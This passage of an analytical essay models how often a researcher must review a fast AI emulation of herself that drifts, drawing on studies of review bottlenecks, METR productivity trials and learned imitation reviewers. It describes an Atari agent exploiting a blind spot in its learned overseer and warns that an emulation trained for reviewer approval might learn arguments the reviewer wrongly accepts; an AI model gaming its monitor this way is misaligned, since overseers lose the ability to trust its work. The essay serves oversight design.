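At the best interval τ, the speedup equals s × e^(−λτ), the emulation's speed multiplied by the chance that it hasn't drifted by then. This is because the emulation should keep working as long as the next hour is expected to add more sound work than the average hour of the whole cycle, including the wait. A longer wait lowers that average, so the emulation should work for longer before each consultation.

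With a 12-hour wait, this leads to stopping every 225 emulated hours, which is very wasteful. By then the emulation has drifted in 89% of cases, and she discards about 60% of what it wrote. Stopping every 63 hours would waste less work, but the speedup would be only 3.4 because the emulation would spend nearly all its time waiting.

However long the interval, the emulation does at most 1/λ hours of sound work on average before it drifts, here 100. That gives the ceiling in the last column,

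1 / (λ(r + w))

which is more useful than the ceiling without drift, because she can't raise it by meeting less often. With a 12-hour wait, making the emulation ten times as fast improves the speedup from 5.3 to 7.4. Halving its rate of drift improves it to 8.5. A builder whose researcher is hard to reach should therefore spend money on fidelity before speed.

If the emulation drifts once per 100 emulated hours, the speedup disappears when the wait and the review together take about 90 hours. If it drifts once per 10 emulated hours, the speedup disappears at about 9 hours, so a single night's delay is enough to eliminate it.

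### Should the emulation carry on while it waits?

In a *non-blocking* consultation, the emulation hands over its work and continues. If it never drifted, it would keep its full speed of 50 however slowly she answered. But if the work she is reviewing contains drift, everything the emulation does before she answers may depend on that drift.

The benefit therefore depends on the wait and the rate of drift. If there is no wait and the emulation hands over its work every 63 emulated hours, continuing to work during her half-hour reviews raises the speedup from 27 to about 31. The emulation then discards about 60 hours of work each time it drifts, up from 35.

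On a non-blocking schedule with a 12-hour wait and a handover every 225 hours, the speedup rises only from 5.3 to 5.7, while the work discarded per drift rises from about 150 hours to nearly 780. A more faithful emulation, drifting only once per 1,000 emulated hours, would gain much more. Its speedup would be about 29 on the same schedule, compared with about 20 on the best blocking schedule.

Discarding text wastes only computing time, but the emulation should stop before any irreversible step, such as sending a safety argument to a developer. It can continue with other steps, or switch to a part of the project that doesn't depend on the work under review.

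She can also fall behind more easily if the emulation carries on instead of stopping until she reviews its work, because it adds another 600 emulated hours to her backlog during each 12-hour night. The builder should limit how much unreviewed work can build up before the emulation has to stop.

### The clock and the person's own hours

Clock speedup is a poor guide to how much of her time the reviews take. One copy that runs all day at 50 times her speed does 1,200 emulated hours of work. If she reviews it every 63 emulated hours, she has 19 half-hour reviews a day, about 9.5 hours in total. Even if the copy stops for each review, she has nearly 14 a day, or almost 7 hours. If it runs only during her 40-hour week and stops for each review, the reviews still take more than 11 hours of that week.

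She can get more from each hour she spends by accepting a lower speedup. With a half-hour review every 63 emulated hours, she gets about 47 hours of sound work per review, or 93 per hour of her time. With a review every 225 emulated hours, she gets 179 per hour of her time. The schedule with the 12-hour wait, which looked poor when measured by clock time, would take about 42 minutes of her day and give her 126 sound emulated hours, roughly three of her working weeks. Someone with other things to do might well prefer it.

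These comparisons treat a sound emulated hour as worth an hour of hers. If most of her value lies in a few good ideas a year, and the emulation mainly does the supporting work, 126 sound hours a day may be worth much less than 126 of her own.

Researchers who study people controlling several robots have a measure for how far one person's attention can stretch, called *fan-out*. They divide *neglect time*, how long a robot works acceptably without attention, by *interaction time*, how long a person needs to set it right, and add one for the robot the person is currently attending to. An emulation at 50 times her speed takes 1.26 hours to do 63 emulated hours, so the fan-out is

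1.26 / 0.5 + 1 = 3.5

She could keep three copies busy if she did nothing else all day. At an interval of 225, she could keep ten busy, but they would waste more of their work.

Doubling the copies' speed halves their neglect time and cuts the fan-out from 3.5 to 2.3. Once she is reviewing full-time, making the copies faster or adding more of them doesn't increase the amount of sound work, because she still gets 93 hours of sound work for each hour of review. Only fewer drifts, shorter reviews or longer intervals between reviews can raise that number, and at this rate of drift longer intervals can't raise it above 200.

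Copies will also have to queue for her. If requests come at random times and each takes exactly half an hour, the average wait is 15 minutes when she spends half her time on reviews, an hour when she spends 80% on them, and 2 hours 15 minutes at 90%. An hour's wait cuts a copy's speedup from 27 to 18, so she should keep plenty of time free or give each copy a fixed appointment.

The copies also need tasks they can do independently. In *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (2026), adding AI agents to a team sped up tasks whose parts could be done at the same time, but barely helped when the steps depended on one another. Even for highly parallel tasks, the speedup stayed well below the limit from Amdahl's law. Ten copies can examine ten attacks at once, but they can't usefully divide up a proof in which each step depends on the one before.

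But copies tend to share faults. If all ten assume that supervisors make independent mistakes, she can find the assumption in one copy and correct it in the rest. The fan-out calculation leaves this out, so it may understate how many copies she can manage, at least for faults that come from the archive or the underlying model.

### Does the reviewing ever stop growing?

Liang argues that human effort grows in proportion to the length of the task, and that better agents reduce the amount per step without changing this. He imagines a task as a chain of decisions, each of which the agent gets right with probability *p*. To keep the chance of an error-free stretch above R, a person has to check the work at least every

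log R / log p

steps. With R = 80%, that is every 22 steps if the agent is 99% reliable and every 223 if it is 99.9% reliable. Either way, a project twice as long needs twice as many checks.

The model is simplified and uses no measurements of people, and Liang admits that the proportionality is largely built into its assumptions. The amount per step also matters more than readers might infer from his conclusion. If a ten-year project needs a thousand consultations, it makes little practical difference that a twenty-year project would need two thousand.

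Liang's most useful observation is that the agent might learn during a task, although he assumes it doesn't. If it did, and the share of decisions that were new to it was 1/*t* at decision *t*, the amount the person had to specify would grow only with the logarithm of the task's length. There would be about 11 new decisions in the first 40,000 and fewer than one in the next 40,000, compared with 400 in each if the share stayed at 1%.

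For the researcher, questions should become rarer within familiar work but not when the project moves to unfamiliar problems, so the truth probably lies between these. Liang's classification puts frontier research in the worst position, because many of its decisions are new and no program can check them.

### What happened when reviewers couldn't keep up

Software companies have already tried producing work faster than people can review it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that AI should double their output within a year. The company measured output in merged *pull requests* (proposed changes to its code).

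By April 2026, the average active developer was writing 2.09 times as many pull requests as in early 2025. The company's total had grown by a factor of 3.1, but it had only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so each reviewer's load doubled. The company didn't slow down to match them. It let reviews become rarer and thinner instead:

| | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
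| Pull requests with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Pull requests with an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

Pull requests labelled as AI-written took about 20% longer from the first human review to merging than others by the same author in the same month, after allowing for size. This is a correlation, since the company chose which ones to label, and those pull requests may have been harder in ways the data doesn't capture. Developers also chose when to start using AI, so He and colleagues are more confident that AI raised output than they are about how much. Their preferred estimate is that AI multiplied a typical developer's output by 1.46, well below the doubling in the raw data.

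The thinner reviews had no obvious effect on quality. The share of changes that developers later reversed didn't rise, and neither did the rate of follow-up bug fixes after AI-written changes. Perhaps much of the old reviewing wasn't needed. But He and colleagues warn that these measures miss slower harm, such as code that is hard to maintain, and drift could easily take as long to appear.

The company's experience suggests how an emulation might keep its speedup but lose its anchoring. Consultations would still be scheduled every 63 emulated hours, but the researcher would approve more of them without comment. Her shorter reviews would raise the calculated speedup, and the emulation would look more faithful because fewer drifts were recorded.

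Something similar may be happening at AI companies. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, quote Anthropic's prediction that human review will become the bottleneck if people can't review code as fast as Claude writes it. They also quote an OpenAI researcher who says he barely looks at raw code any more. In the open-source AI projects they studied, output rose while human review comments per line of code fell.

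They propose that an independent auditor pick an important piece of work and ask the people responsible to explain it without help from AI. If they can't, work on it stops until they can. The researcher could do this without spending much time. Once a week, a colleague would choose one result she had approved and ask her to defend it at a whiteboard. If she couldn't, she would know that her half-hour reviews had become a formality.

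### How often do agents need a person?

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives a very rough idea of how often today's research agents need correcting. Over half of its agents' successful tasks that would take a person 4 to 8 hours involved at least one human intervention. By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, with a workday being eight hours.

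If interventions came at a constant rate and exactly half of the 6-hour tasks needed one, there would be one per 9 hours of human work. An emulation that drifted about that often, say once per 10 emulated hours, would have a best speedup of about 10 with no wait. She would have to meet with it every 16 emulated hours, or every 20 minutes of its working time.

But an intervention doesn't always mean the agent drifted, since the researcher may have changed her mind or added something the agent couldn't have known. The figure also leaves out failed tasks, and these agents weren't imitating anyone. Still, the figure suggests that one drift per 100 emulated hours, the rate used in most of the calculations here, may be optimistic.

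Direct measurements of how AI affects people's speed are uncertain. In a randomised trial METR ran in early 2025, experienced open-source developers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI. METR began a larger trial that August, and *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) explains why that trial's results were unreliable.

In the new estimates, AI reduced task time by 18% for developers who had also been in the first trial and by 4% for new recruits, but both ranges included no effect. According to METR (2026), 30% to 50% of the developers said they had withheld some tasks from the trial because they didn't want to do them without AI, so the trial probably missed the tasks where AI helped most. Some developers also worked on something else while an agent ran, which made it hard to tell how long a task had taken. The researcher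 would have the same problem measuring her own speedup, so she should record clock time and her own hours separately.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) avoids this by counting only active human hours. Participants had eight hours to make a training script run faster, using one of two Claude models assigned at random. Those using the newer model, Fable 5, took about 4.4 hours to match what those using Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speedup of 1.8 times. The study is a pilot on one task with an easily measured result, and it compares two models rather than work with and without AI.

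People's estimates of how much AI speeds them up can far exceed the gain in what their organisation achieves. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic, whose employees said its best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. Benchmark scores for the company's models were improving at 1.9 times their earlier rate. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR called the employees' answers very weak evidence and noted that individual gains don't add up to the same acceleration for a whole company.

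Amdahl's law might explain part of the gap, but not all of it, because the two numbers measure different things. METR saw no evidence of bottlenecks that would stop further progress over the next 12 months, though it wasn't confident about this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is missing most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because Anthropic removed it, so outsiders can't check the reasoning.

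### Could somebody else do the reviewing?

If colleagues took two of every three reviews, the researcher would spend about 3 hours a day on reviews instead of 9.5. Colleagues could catch a broken proof or a missing experiment as well as she could, and perhaps better, since the emulation's reasoning would seem less natural to them.

But a colleague's corrections make the emulation more like the colleague. If three people correct it, the result may be a good research assistant, but nobody can claim that it still thinks as she does. Colleagues should therefore correct plain errors and refer matters of judgment to her. If they referred one review in four, she would have about 2.4 hours of reviewing a day. To find out what they were missing, she could review a few of the cases they had approved, without being shown their verdicts.

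The builder could also train a model to imitate her as a reviewer. *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) tested this with programs learning to play Atari games. A person watched each game at reduced speed and blocked any action that would cause a "catastrophe", such as moving the paddle too low in Pong. A second network learned from these decisions and, once it was good enough, took over the blocking at full speed.

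In Pong and Space Invaders, the imitation reviewer blocked every catastrophe. In Road Runner, where the catastrophes were more varied, it cut deaths from 0.005 to 0.0001 per frame. An earlier version failed badly because the playing program could earn extra points by dying at the right moment, and after 16 million frames it found a spot at the top of the screen where the reviewer didn't detect the danger. Saunders and colleagues spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the training examples, which reduced deaths by a factor of 20.

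They estimate the human labour as

C = t × ρ × N

where *t* is the time a person needs to judge one action, ρ is the number of actions they see for each catastrophe, and N is the number of catastrophes the reviewer needs as examples. For Pong, 0.8 seconds × 166 × 120 comes to about four hours. Once the playing program had learned to avoid catastrophes, ρ rose to about 100,000. Starting with a program that careful would have taken 110 days of labelling. For Montezuma's Revenge, a game with many rooms to explore, they estimated at least a year.

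The same formula gives a rough estimate of how much of the researcher's time this takes. Suppose she needs a minute to judge each decision and the reviewer needs 120 examples of decisions she rejects. If the emulation gets 2% of its decisions wrong, she has to judge 6,000, which takes 100 hours. If it gets 0.1% wrong, she needs 2,000 hours, a full working year. Training a reviewer therefore takes longer as the emulation improves.

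Saunders and colleagues suggest looking for catastrophes deliberately instead of waiting for them. To do that here, a colleague could plant bad decisions in the emulation's work. If half the decisions the reviewer saw were planted, reviewing 240 would produce 120 rejections in four hours. But she might learn to spot what the colleague considers a bad decision and still miss the bad decisions the emulation makes.

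A simulated reviewer that imitates the researcher is also an emulation of her, so if the builder makes it from the same archive and underlying model as the first emulation, it will probably approve many of that emulation's mistakes. The Road Runner failure is also a reason not to train the first emulation to win the reviewer's approval, because the emulation might learn to make whatever arguments the reviewer wrongly accepts.

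She would therefore have to check the reviewer too, but that could take much less time than doing its job. Suppose the reviewer catches 80% of drifts immediately and takes no time to run. Uncaught drift then occurs once per 500 emulated hours instead of once per 100. The best interval between consultations with her rises from 63 to about 150 emulated hours, and the speedup rises from 27 to 37. For a copy that runs all day, her reviewing falls from 9.5 hours a day to 4. If she also made two of the reviewer's decisions herself each day, without seeing its answers, she would have 60 comparisons after a month, enough to notice if it had become badly unreliable.

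### When is a copy worth its price?

Some AIs that do research don't need this anchoring, because they don't imitate anyone and a computer scores their work. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had agents running Claude Opus 4.8 try to fix ten known faults in language models, such as flattery and deception. For each fault, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They proposed training methods, tried them on a small model, and used the benchmark scores to decide what to try next.

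The best methods reduced all ten faults, and the improvements carried over to larger models and to a benchmark the agents had never seen. For seven of the faults, Chen and colleagues also collected ideas from 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. The agents passed the best human idea after 6.4 hours on average. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison was uneven, because the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results and the agents' score was the best of about 150 attempts.

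They also compared 30 runs that started from a human researcher's idea with 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. The two groups did about equally well. In work that a benchmark can score, a person's sense of direction therefore added no measurable benefit, although all the agents had first read the same human-written literature.

Copying a particular researcher for work like this would waste her time. Chen and colleagues chose these faults partly because existing benchmarks could measure them, and they contrast these faults with harder problems, such as supervising AI systems on tasks that people can't judge reliably. The researcher's question about supervision is one of those harder problems, because no benchmark measures whether she has defined success correctly.

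One of their agents costs about $4 an hour to run, and they paid human researchers $150 an hour. At those rates, a 63-hour interval costs roughly $5 of computing and $75 of the researcher's time, and yields 47 sound hours at about $1.70 each. Her time makes up 94% of the cost. Unanchored work costs far less, about 8 cents per emulated hour. An emulation at 50 times her speed might cost far more than $4 an hour to run, but anchored work would still be cheap compared with her own.

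The strongest alternative to the emulation is probably an ordinary agent that has her notes and that she reviews on the same schedule. It would also produce conceptual work, and nobody would have to build a copy of her. The copy is worth building only if it needs fewer corrections, because otherwise all she gains from it is a more familiar style. Suppose the ordinary agent takes a direction she would reject once per 10 emulated hours, and the emulation does so once per 100. The best speedups with no wait are then 10 for the agent and 27 for the emulation, and each hour she spends reviewing yields about 16 hours of sound work from the agent and 93 from the emulation.

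Nobody appears to have made this comparison, but she could make it in a few weeks. The builder would give both systems the same problems, rewrite their reports in the same neutral style, and have her review them without knowing which system wrote each one. She would record how often she had to correct each system and how long the reviews took.

She may be able to use more than one system during the project. Chen and colleagues suggest that people choose the benchmarks, agents search for methods, and people refine what the agents find. She and her emulation could decide what counts as a successful scheme and which attacks matter. Ordinary agents could then search for attacks that defeat a given scheme, since a program can check whether an attack succeeded.
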